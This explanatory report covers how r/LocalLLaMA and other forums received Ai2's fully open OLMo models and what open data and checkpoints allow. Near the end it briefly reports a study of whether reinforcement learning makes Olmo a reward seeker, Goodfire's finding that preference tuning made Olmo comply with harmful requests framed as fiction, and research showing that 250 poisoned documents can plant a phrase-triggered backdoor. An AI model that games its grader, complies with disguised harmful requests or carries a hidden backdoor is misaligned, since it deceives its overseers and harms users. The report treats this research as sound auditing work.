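# How r/LocalLLaMA received fully open language models such as OLMo

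## What is a fully open model, and what is r/LocalLLaMA?

r/LocalLLaMA is a discussion forum on Reddit for people who run large language models on their own computers. To do that they need models whose files anyone can download. Most such models come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Google, which publish the finished model but not the text they trained it on. A few organizations publish the text and the training software as well. Two of them matter most here: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that makes the OLMo models, and EleutherAI, the research group behind an earlier set of models called Pythia.

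This report is about how the forum received these more open models, and whether their transparency mattered much to people who mainly wanted a good model to run at home. Its account of the forum relies on published work about r/LocalLLaMA, not on the threads themselves.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters or weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them.

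The work starts with pretraining data. For the first OLMo, Ai2 built a collection called Dolma. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents. Most of it is web pages. The rest is computer code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and 80 billion tokens of Reddit. Ai2 filtered the documents by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, mixed the sources and cut the text into tokens.

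Training code then feeds this text to the model in batches. After each batch, the code adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have predicted that text a little better. OLMo's main 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, so the code adjusted its parameters close to 600,000 times. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. At the end they have a base model, which can continue a piece of text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

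Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe that begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from example prompts and answers. The next stage is preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded only when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a maths problem. *Tülu 3* reports that, on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes, had public post-training data.

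### What each kind of release gives away

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data and full recipe stay private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and recipe, and usually with intermediate checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the second OLMo generation, makes the same distinction and describes open weights as only the final product of a long development process.

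Weights alone are enough to run a model, compress it or train it further, but they do not show what data it was trained on, and nobody can repeat the training from them. With the first OLMo, a researcher can also reconstruct the contents and order of every training batch.

| Part of the process | Open-weight model | Tülu 3 405B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | private | private (Meta's) | public |
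| Pretraining code and recipe | private | private (Meta's) | public |
| Final weights | public | public | public |
| Post-training data | usually private | public | public |
| Post-training code and recipe | usually private | public | public |

Many releases fall between the outer columns. Groeneveld and colleagues found that, among the models of their day, Mixtral came with weights and a brief report, MPT with a description of its dataset's make-up but not the dataset itself, and Falcon with part of its dataset. They counted Pythia and BLOOM, a large multilingual model, as the most open. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that grades models on many components, also treats openness as a matter of degree. Its maintainers note that Meta markets Llama as "open source" although little besides the weights is available.

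Nathan Lambert, an Ai2 researcher, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the first OLMo models and code had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but that the Dolma dataset had a separate Ai2 licence. One reader replied that people had to agree to a form to get the data. Lambert called the release "close to" open source and said the debate was still going on.

OLMo is nonetheless unusually open by outside measures. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched its Openness Index in December 2025, it gave the OLMo family 89 points, the highest score on the list. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which it also considered highly open, scored 67. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked shipped the data recipe. Mozilla, like many people in the field, uses "open" for anything with downloadable weights,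 so the word alone gives readers very little information.

### The releases that matter here

- April 2023: EleutherAI's Pythia. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, presented 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each. They trained eight sizes on a public dataset called the Pile and the same eight on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model saw the same text in the same order. They wanted a controlled instrument for research and put consistency ahead of performance.
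- February 2024: OLMo, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, with Dolma, the training code, training logs and hundreds of checkpoints.
- November 2024: Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training recipe, in the form of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. OLMo 2 followed in the same month, at 7 and 13 billion. A Tülu model with 405 billion parameters came out on 30 January 2025.
- March 2025: OLMo 2 32B. Ai2's *Language models* page gives its training length as up to 6 trillion tokens.
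- November 2025: Olmo 3 (Ai2 had by now dropped most of the capitals), at 7 and 32 billion parameters, including versions that write out their reasoning before they answer. In Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement the institute promised the whole "model flow", by which it means every stage, checkpoint and dataset. An update, Olmo 3.1, followed on 12 December.
- March 2026: Olmo Hybrid, at 7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a design that replaces three quarters of the usual attention layers, which look back over all the preceding text, with layers that carry forward a compact running state.

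On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that follows Pythia's approach. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) named Pythia as the suite researchers had relied on for this kind of work.

Pythia and Olmicro are the research tools on this list, and most of their models are too small to be useful as general assistants. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have chat versions, and these are the ones forum members would consider running on their own computers.

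### Tülu and the argument over the label

The name Tülu refers to a post-training recipe that Ai2 has applied to base models of very different openness. The Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all start from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 published everything it did to them, but what Meta did beforehand remains private, and openness about post-training doesn't make up for that. The European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry lists the base model's pretraining data as unknown. It also lists a Llama licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, has not approved. The entry praises Ai2's effort to publish its finetuning code.

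Ai2 also applied the recipe to its own base model, OLMo 2 32B, using a slightly later version called Tülu 3.1. Ai2 had made that model's pretraining public too, so in this case the whole training process is open.

Participants on the OSI's forum argued over this distinction in March 2025, after one of them opened a thread, *OLMo 2 32B*, to ask whether the new model met the OSI's definition of open source AI. The first person to reply accused Ai2 of "deceptive marketing", saying that a few of its models were open source but many were based on "proprietary Llama". They also objected to how Ai2 had presented its benchmark table. Others answered that Mistral and Qwen, the rivals in that table, had not opened their training pipelines. One participant, who helps maintain the European index's openness ranking, said that OLMo 2 ranked first in it.

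The critic has a point about Tülu. Lambert and colleagues called their Llama-based models "fully-open" in the summary of their paper, but the models are not fully open under the definition used here. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes the largest model more accurately, as an application of "fully open post-training recipes" to an open-weight model. Lambert also acknowledges in The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*, an article on the March release, that Tülu 3 405B is not fully open source because Ai2 had no part in its pretraining.

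The complaint doesn't apply to OLMo, though, because Ai2 pretrained those models itself and published the data, code and checkpoints. The critic's evidence concerns Tülu, a different product line, while the thread had started with a question about OLMo 2 32B. The complaint does show how easily a reader could confuse the two, since Ai2 released both within months of each other and described them in nearly the same words. Ai2 still uses the Tülu name. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, dated 1 December 2026, announces a small research agent. Anyone judging a Tülu model has to look up which base it started from.

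### The forum

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published description of r/LocalLLaMA. The earliest posts in its collection date from 10 March 2023, two weeks after Meta released the first LLaMA model, which gave the forum its name. The forum has long since widened to cover any model that people can run locally. Excluding bots and deleted material, the researchers counted 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 61,408 different commenters up to 30 January 2025. By April 2025 the forum ranked in the top 1% of Reddit communities by size.

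r/LocalLLaMA also has some standing outside Reddit. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 remark by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, that he trusted pretty much only two evaluations of language models, Chatbot Arena and the subreddit's comments.

Hobbyists, curious beginners and people who work in the industry all post on r/LocalLLaMA. They compare models, ask for help with installation, and share software and further-trained versions of other people's models. Often someone posts an unfinished project and others complete it. For example, the developer of WizardVicunaLM, a further-trained model, lacked the computing power to train larger versions, so other members lent theirs and published the results at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

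Members gave several reasons for running models at home. One used a model in therapy work and had to keep patients' conversations private. An unannounced change to a commercial service had broken another member's work. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens locally cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest online service. Many disliked the refusals built into commercial models. Downloadable weights are enough for all of these purposes. A member who cares only about privacy or cost gains nothing from a public training set, which is the clearest reason to expect full openness to be secondary on the forum.

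Some members care on principle about what counts as open source. Lee and colleagues distinguish "purists", who hold to a strict meaning of the term, from "pragmatists", who welcome whatever they can use. Some purists insist on data and code as well as weights, so that other people can rebuild the model, while others think open code for running the model is enough.

The study is good evidence about what members want from a model, but it has limits. The researchers sorted the posts into topics by computer, then closely read a sample of 134 posts and 2,270 comments. They drew the sample from the most-discussed posts in the topics they had picked, so quieter threads are missing. One researcher did all the coding. The collection stops before OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid came out, so it provides no direct evidence about those three models.

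### Memory and quantization

Whatever members think about openness, a model first has to fit on their hardware. It runs at a comfortable speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory, preferably the memory of a graphics card. Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. Quantization stores them at lower precision. At 4 bits the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes plus some overhead, and Willison (2023), a software developer, got the first LLaMA 7B down to 4 gigabytes and running on a laptop on 11 March 2023, a day after the forum's first recorded posts. The same arithmetic for the larger sizes, in gigabytes and for the parameters alone, gives:

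| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 | 3.5 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 16 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 35 |
| 405 billion | 810 | about 203 |

A long conversation needs more memory. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) gives an idea of what an enthusiast can afford. Hegghammer paid £1,500 for two used graphics cards with a total of 48 gigabytes of memory, and in October 2026 the strongest model he could run on them at a decent speed was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Going beyond 48 gigabytes would have cost him several thousand pounds more, and hardware for the largest downloadable models would cost £30,000 to £40,000. An Olmo model with 32 billion parameters would fit on his cards at 4 bits, but Tülu 3 405B would be far too large.

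Lower precision can also make a model's answers worse, and members put a good deal of effort into measuring how much, since the loss varies. Lee and colleagues describe people pooling their test results for 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit versions of a model, and the posts they sampled include several such comparisons for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Volunteers often produce the compressed files, and they also fix whatever stops a new model from working with llama.cpp, the program that most home set-ups are built around. Lee and colleagues would like developers to do more of this work and to make sure that a model runs in the common tools on release day.

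The memory limit also means that a fully open model competes with other models of about the same size. Somebody with room for about 30 billion parameters can load either Olmo or Qwen, and even a modest difference in quality between them is easy to notice. Making the training data public doesn't change how much memory Olmo needs or improve its answers.

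## How did r/LocalLLaMA respond to fully open releases?

Reddit refused access to the threads, so this section relies on newsletters and other pages that describe them. These cover the response to Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 in some detail, but there is much less detail on other releases. Members welcomed Olmo 3, especially its checkpoints, and noticed that Tülu 3 was a Llama model with further training. In the comments on both announcements, they also discussed how to run the models at home.

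### How the newsletter summaries work

Most of the evidence comes from AI News, a newsletter that summarizes each day's AI discussion on Reddit, Twitter and the chat service Discord. Its issue of 27 November 2024, *OLMo 2*, covered 7 subreddits, 433 Twitter accounts and 29 Discord servers, but its r/LocalLLaMA section included only four posts. Lee and colleagues' count works out at about 76 posts a day on r/LocalLLaMA, so the newsletter leaves out nearly all of them.

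For each post, AI News gives the title, the score, the number of comments and a few bullet points about the discussion. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024) writes the summaries, and it seems to work from only some of the comments. One item in the 22 November issue, *LMSys killed Model Versioning (gpt 4o 1120, gemini exp 1121)* (2024), ends with a stray remark from the model about "the comments provided". The bullet points also don't show how many people held a view, so one that describes the community as optimistic could be based on a single comment.

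Some of the summaries are wrong. The 18 March 2025 issue of AI News, *Cohere's Command A claims #3 open model spot (after DeepSeek and Gemma)* (2025), lists seven posts under r/LocalLLaMA, most of them about AI-generated video and images. Five of the seven had appeared in the previous issue, *not much happened today* (2025), with the same scores but under other subreddits. The 21 November 2025 issue (AI News, 2025) appears to list one post twice, and part of its summary of that post describes a Reddit login prompt.

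The newsletter is therefore reasonable evidence that a post existed, of roughly how much attention it had received by then, and of what some of the comments were about. It can't show what most members thought.

### OLMo 2 and the missing thread

The editor led the 27 November issue with OLMo 2, which Ai2 had just released, and judged it roughly equal to Llama 3.1 8B. The summary of Discord discussions also mentioned the model, but the r/LocalLLaMA section did not, and it is hard to know what that omission means.

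The top post in that section, with a score of 118 and 66 comments, was about compressing Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 4 bits with a method called AutoRound. The poster reported that the compressed model performed as well as the original. Some members replied that the test, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, might be too easy to reveal any damage. Others objected to the word "lossless" because compressing a model this way always loses some information. The remaining posts were about a small vision model that runs on a laptop, faster software for Apple computers, and a system that sends each question to a specialized model.

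OLMo 2's absence from the list doesn't establish that the forum was indifferent to it, because the issue covers only 26 and 27 November and the newsletter doesn't explain how it chooses posts. A thread may have collected most of its votes after the newsletter went out, or a later issue may have included it. The top post had 118 votes, so a thread with several hundred would probably have made the list. Most likely no OLMo 2 thread was that popular in those two days, but one with 50 or 100 votes is quite possible.

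AI News can be very selective in its r/LocalLLaMA section. For 21 November 2025, the day after the Olmo 3 announcement, the section contained only the words "nothing met our bar". A forum of that size would still have had new posts, especially since its members had been discussing a big release the day before.

### What the newsletter recorded, release by release

The table shows the newsletter issue closest to each of four releases. The newsletter later replaced the label "score" with "activity", and the two numbers are not comparable.

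| Release | Issue | In the forum section? | Highest figure in that section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 22 November 2024 | yes, score 117 | score 476 |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B | 27 November 2024 | no | score 118 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 14 March 2025 | no | score 982 |
| Olmo 3 | 20 November 2025 | yes, activity 681 | activity 681 |

We found no reports of how r/LocalLLaMA reacted to Pythia, the first OLMo, Tülu 3 405B, Olmo 3.1 or Olmo Hybrid, though members may well have discussed all of them. AI News covered the first OLMo in February 2024, but that coverage doesn't show how the forum received it. Pythia came out when the forum was only a few weeks old.

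#### Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 post had 23 comments and a score of 117, which ranked fifth among the seven posts in AI News that day. The top post, with 476, was about running a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple laptop at 11 tokens per second. Five days later, a score of 117 would have ranked second, so a post's score is hard to interpret without comparing it to others from the same day.

Commenters pointed out almost at once that Ai2 had finetuned the models from Llama 3.1 rather than building them from scratch. No argument over this appears in the summary, though people on the OSI's forum would argue about the same distinction four months later. Members had already made 4-bit versions and files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads. Someone also shared news that Ai2 would update its "completely open-source" OLMo models that month, so at least a few readers were expecting OLMo 2.

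According to the summary, the 8B model beat Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the 70B model beat Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results are not attributed to tests by members and may repeat Ai2's own figures.

#### OLMo 2 32B

Ai2 announced OLMo 2 32B on 13 March 2025. The next day's issue of AI News included seven posts from r/LocalLLaMA, none about the new model. Three were about QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model with almost the same number of parameters. A joke about the self-doubt in its output scored 982. Another post, with a score of 256 and 117 comments, reported that QwQ had narrowly beaten the much larger DeepSeek R1 on the LiveBench benchmark, 71.96 to 71.57.

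This still doesn't show how the forum received OLMo 2 32B. A thread about the release would most likely have gone up on 13 March, which neither this issue nor the next one covers. The next issue is also the one with the wrong posts under r/LocalLLaMA.

Two other posts that day were about Sesame, a speech model company that had led people to expect an open release of the system behind an impressive demo. Members complained that what it published was slow and lacked several parts of the demo, including the language model and speech recognition. They cared a good deal about whether the company had kept its word. Their complaints, as summarized, were about parts they needed to run the system, not training data.

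Members wondered how companies had trained their open-weight models. In the AutoRound thread, some speculated that Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 with quantization in mind, because it seemed to lose less quality when compressed than Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. In the LiveBench thread, some suspected Alibaba of optimizing its models for benchmarks. A public training recipe and dataset would help answer both questions, though neither thread's summary mentions anyone asking for them.

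#### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 had the warmest reception on record. On 20 November 2025, AI News (2025) put it first in the forum section, ahead of a post with an activity of 459 about a home cluster of Nvidia machines. By then the newsletter had combined its coverage of r/LocalLLaMA and a similar forum, r/localLLM, and it doesn't identify which one the Olmo 3 post came from. The issue's lead story was Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. A year earlier, OLMo 2 was in the headline but missing from the forum section, so the newsletter's headlines are a poor guide to what interested the forum.

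Commenters were pleased that anyone with the resources could now build such a model from scratch. They also appreciated the checkpoints from different stages of training, which they considered useful for transparency and research. According to the summary, Olmo 3 had caught up with open-weight models, and people hoped Olmo 4 would overtake those of similar size. The complaint that fully open models lag is only implied here, since a model that has caught up must have been behind. The summary is also inconsistent, because its opening suggests Olmo 3 itself might surpass the open-weight models, while the more detailed bullet points mention that hope only for Olmo 4. The bullet points are probably closer to what people wrote.

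Other commenters wanted a model that was easier to run. Olmo 3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation and can run faster on modest hardware. They singled out one such model, Qwen3-30B, as the most usable on a moderate computer, and were interested in a fully open equivalent. Dense models, they said, needed something like an Nvidia 3090 graphics card to run efficiently.

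Some users also looked for a GGUF file of the 32B reasoning version, Think, but there wasn't one yet. People who rely on llama.cpp can't use a model until somebody makes that file. Members had already made one for Tülu 3 by the time the newsletter reported on the model.

### A member's test of Molmo

This record includes only one test of an Ai2 model by a forum member. The test was of Molmo, a family of models that can answer questions about images. Molmo wasn't fully open, because two of its four models started from Alibaba's Qwen2 and its image encoder came from OpenAI, which had not released the encoder's training data.

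In Interconnects' *Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo*, Nathan Lambert compared Molmo with Meta's new Llama vision models. Llama scored 6 points higher on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but 1 to 4 points lower on four other tests. Lambert also linked to what he called "an independent replication of the evaluations" by a member of r/LocalLLaMA, but he gave no figures from it and didn't say which tests the member had run or how closely the results agreed.

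Lambert worked at Ai2 at the time and had little reason to link to a test that made Molmo look bad. His link shows that a member checked published results, but without the figures it does little to confirm them. The member also didn't need full openness to run the check, since Ai2 had not yet released Molmo's dataset.

### Ai2's own presence on Reddit

Ai2 has also taken part in the forum. LLM Daily (2025), another newsletter, announced that researchers from the Olmo and Molmo teams would answer questions for an hour on 16 December 2025. Users could send in questions beforehand, for example about training methods. The next day's LLM Daily linked to the thread on r/LocalLLaMA. Ai2 released Molmo 2 on the day of the session, so the session was also good publicity.

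Neither issue covers what members asked or what they thought of the answers. The second also gives the release date of Olmo 3 as 15 December, almost four weeks after the actual release, perhaps because the date came from the thread.

Ai2 seems to have become more interested in Reddit over time. An earlier version of its *Media center* page, on which the newest release was from December 2024, listed only Discord for people who wanted to discuss its work. The page now lists Reddit as well. Lambert, who has since left Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo 3 "really landed". That fits the forum summary, although he had worked on the model and wasn't writing about Reddit specifically.

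### Hacker News

One commenter on Hacker News, a general technology news forum, remarked on how little attention Olmo 3 had received. A snapshot on fp.news, a site that displays Hacker News submissions, shows one link to Ai2's announcement with 24 points and no comments after an hour. A submission about Nano Banana Pro had 1,015 points and 586 comments, but it had been up for 16 hours. Olmo 3 also had at least one other submission, so the 24 points are only part of its total.

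The commenter may have been right about Hacker News, but the remark doesn't apply to r/LocalLLaMA, where the same announcement appears to have been one of the day's biggest posts. Hacker News readers follow all sorts of technology, so posts about a new language model share their attention with unrelated stories. The same snapshot includes stories about sending files between Android phones and iPhones and about Australia's social media ban for teenagers.

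## What can users do with open data and training code?

r/LocalLLaMA members who praised Olmo 3 mentioned its checkpoints and the chance to build such a model from scratch. Few of them could afford to build one, but public data and code also have cheaper uses, some of which a university group or even one person can manage. People who only download the finished model benefit mostly from what those groups and individuals learn.

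### Tracing an answer to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds phrases in it that also occur, word for word, in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B that data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to scan for every answer. Ai2 therefore builds an index in advance. It treats every position in the training text as the start of a string and sorts all these strings in dictionary order. OlmoTrace then works in five steps:

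1. For each token in the answer, it looks up the text that runs from there to the end of the answer. The index rarely contains the whole string, but the lookup finds where the string would go in the sorted list. One of its two neighbours there shares the longest opening with it, and that opening is the longest matching phrase from that point. The tool drops phrases that sit inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
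2. It keeps the phrases that are long and unusual. To find them it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and picks the phrases with the lowest results. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's test, keeps 23 phrases.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases, and snippets that come from the same document.
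5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer, and colours them by relevance.

OlmoTrace's first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. In one of Ai2's examples, it matched a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair to a web page that the user can open and judge. In another, it matched a line from a Tolkien-style story to Hobbit fan fiction.

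The matches are often less helpful than these. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the results for 98 conversations from inside Ai2, and it rated 63.3% of the top-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five as relevant.

Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried the tool by asking the 32B Think model for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. He hoped to see where it had picked up such claims, but none of the documents the tool returned was about him. One contained the phrase "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", and another was about a different software engineer. The matches show where the model could have learned the stock phrases of a conference biography, but they don't explain the false claims, which a user would most want to trace.

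A Hacker News commenter had much the same experience after asking Olmo 3 to recommend a programming language. Some of the pages OlmoTrace matched to the answer were about the languages, while others only contained the phrase "steeper learning curve". The commenter couldn't check any of the answer's claims this way, and compared the result to linking every word to its dictionary entry. Someone from Ai2 agreed, and replied that OlmoTrace was meant to show that even small phrases come from the training data, not to verify answers. They said a search system that checked the answer afterwards would do that much better.

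The reply is consistent with the paper, where Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. OlmoTrace can't show why a model responds as it does, so the reply conflicts with Ai2's promise in its Olmo 3 launch announcement, which Willison quotes, that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

Exact matching also breaks down when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OlmoTrace on code with renamed variables. It reports that OlmoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method beyond 15, because each new name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions and found little copied text. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision,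 though a decision is presumably only a few words long.

Other methods can come closer to showing what caused a model's answers. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected a model's answers. They sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's data. Fiction, support threads and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on the model's answers to questions about social situations. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on those questions fell further than when they did the same with random documents from the same category. This is much better evidence than a shared phrase, and they could get it only because they knew what Olmo 3 had been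 trained on.

### Watching abilities form

With checkpoints, researchers can test a model at different points in training and see when a behavior began, which the finished model alone can't show. Pythia's 154 checkpoints per model include one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps and one every thousand steps after that. Biderman and colleagues used them to study when accuracy starts to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, this happened only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models hardly showed the effect.

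They also asked whether a model is more likely to memorize text that appears early or late in training. Position made no difference, so a developer couldn't stop a model from memorizing a private document by moving the document to another part of the run. Researchers need both the checkpoints and the order of the training data to answer this question.

Researchers still use Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tested 27 Pythia checkpoints and 42 from three stages of Olmo 3. But Pythia is a poor stand-in for current models. Ai2 points out in *Introducing Olmicro* that Pythia's largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at once.

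Olmicro repeats the experiment with a current design. Its five models share one recipe and come with 1,707 checkpoints. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, explains why existing small models were unsuitable. Developers trained the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models partly on the outputs of larger models, so a difference between two sizes may come from those outputs. The better fully open models start at 7 billion parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive.

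| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Estimated training time on one eight-GPU node | Estimated memory for 64K tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 423 billion | 1 day | 520 MiB |
| 450 million | 754 billion | 2.8 days | 780 MiB |
| 810 million | 1.42 trillion | 8.8 days | 792 MiB |
| 1.4 billion | 2.59 trillion | 28 days | 1.03 GiB |
| 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | 103 days | 1.55 GiB |

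The times cover all three training stages and assume Nvidia's B300 chips running at half their peak speed. Ai2 trained every model on 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary, whereas the Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Results on the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's benchmark average to within 0.3 points, according to Ai2's announcement. A researcher can therefore try an idea on a small model with some hope that it will also work on a larger one.

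The memory column would interest r/LocalLLaMA most. Only one in five Olmicro layers is an ordinary attention layer, whose memory grows with the conversation. The rest keep a state of fixed size, as in Olmo Hybrid. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports Ai2's estimate that the 2.7B model needs 1.55 GiB for 64K tokens, against 7.50 GiB for an all-attention model of the same size. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the parameters take up another 5.4 gigabytes at 16 bits. The saving comes from the architecture, so an open-weight model with the same layers would have it too. PyTorchKR notes that Alibaba already uses a similar design in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5.

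### Checking for test questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without being able to solve new ones. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had suspected Alibaba of tuning its models for benchmarks. In a passage that Willison quotes, Nathan Lambert cites two papers suggesting that Qwen models' gains from reinforcement learning on maths may partly reflect contaminated data. Outsiders have to infer contamination in Qwen from how the model behaves, but they can search Olmo's training data for benchmark questions.

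The search engine behind OlmoTrace counts how often any string occurs, so users can easily look for a test question, but the results are harder to interpret. On a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one of OLMo's calculation steps word for word in its post-training data. The step calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which many exercises require, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem. Finding no match isn't conclusive either, because the search would miss a reworded or translated question. Ai2 says it removed test material from Olmo 3's data much more thoroughly than before, and outsiders can search for anything it missed.

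Home users can benefit from open data without checking it themselves. If somebody else has checked it, users have more reason to trust the published scores when choosing a model.

### Continuing from a checkpoint

A checkpoint also lets researchers change the later part of a training run without repeating the earlier part. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from Pythia checkpoints, using the same data but with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Repeating the last 21% takes about 63 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the full run. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the targeted test. Because the rest of the data stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the change to the pronouns.

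Ai2 designed Olmicro to make it easier to experiment with individual training stages. In Olmo 3, the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, carries its running averages from one stage to the next. Olmicro starts each stage with a fresh optimizer and keeps only the weights from the previous stage. PyTorchKR explains that researchers can therefore use any pretraining checkpoint to start a mid-training experiment, in which the model trains further on a smaller, better selected dataset. Ai2 also published the optimizer's saved state for people who want to resume a run exactly where it stopped.

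Some experiments are small enough for one person to run with public files. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, describes a training-course project that repeated a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. That study had looked for models that learn to please whatever grades them instead of doing the task. vigji tested Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect, though one course project can't settle the question. The project relied on the checkpoints, which a company could publish even if it kept its training data private.

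### Does this help people who only run models?

One objection to the value of open data is that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a model, so the data changes little for everyone else. This came up on Hacker News when a commenter wanted to exclude certain sources before Olmo answered, such as newspapers when asking about climate change. Another replied that this would mean retraining the model every time, which wasn't really possible. A third was glad that Ai2 did this work but preferred a faster Qwen model for daily use. Even PyTorchKR, which is enthusiastic about Olmicro, recommends it more to researchers and graduate students with few graphics cards than to people choosing a model for a service.

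The objection is right about the cost. Training Olmicro 2.7B, a small model by the forum's standards, takes about a week on 128 data-centre GPUs. OlmoTrace also needs a lot of storage, and Ai2 keeps its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. People normally use it on Ai2's website, which doesn't suit those who run Olmo at home to keep their questions private.

Ai2 says people can learn a great deal without retraining a model. When it announced its November releases, it argued that outside researchers had already used its data and checkpoints to find problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Georgia Tech study supports this, since two researchers carried it out on a sample of less than half a percent of the documents.

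Fine-tuning is a weaker example of what open data and training code allow, because people can also fine-tune open-weight models. Ai2 also provides a tested fine-tuning dataset that users can edit or apply to another model, as Ai2 did when it used the Tülu recipe on Llama. This is probably the most direct benefit for forum members who make their own versions of models.

The best case for auditing comes from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had investigated Olmo's preference tuning, which made the model more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, then tested changes to those examples. It also found that the same training had made Olmo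 more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, an effect few people would have thought to test for. Ai2 has an interest in publicizing this work, but Goodfire could not have traced part of the problem to specific examples if the data had been private.

### What weights can't rule out

The broadest argument for open training data concerns model behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. In May 2025, Willison discussed Lambert's claim that many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek models, even on their own servers, because the models come from China. Willison attributed this to the private training data, arguing that without it nobody can be certain that a model won't insert security holes into the code it writes. Lambert saw an opportunity for OLMo and admitted his bias. But he also listed Mistral, whose training data is also private, among the models that could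 benefit. Many buyers may therefore care more about where a model comes from than about whether they can inspect its data.

Willison returned to the subject in November, after Anthropic showed that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor in a large model. Such a backdoor stays inactive until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it. He thought the finding made open training data "an even bigger deal".

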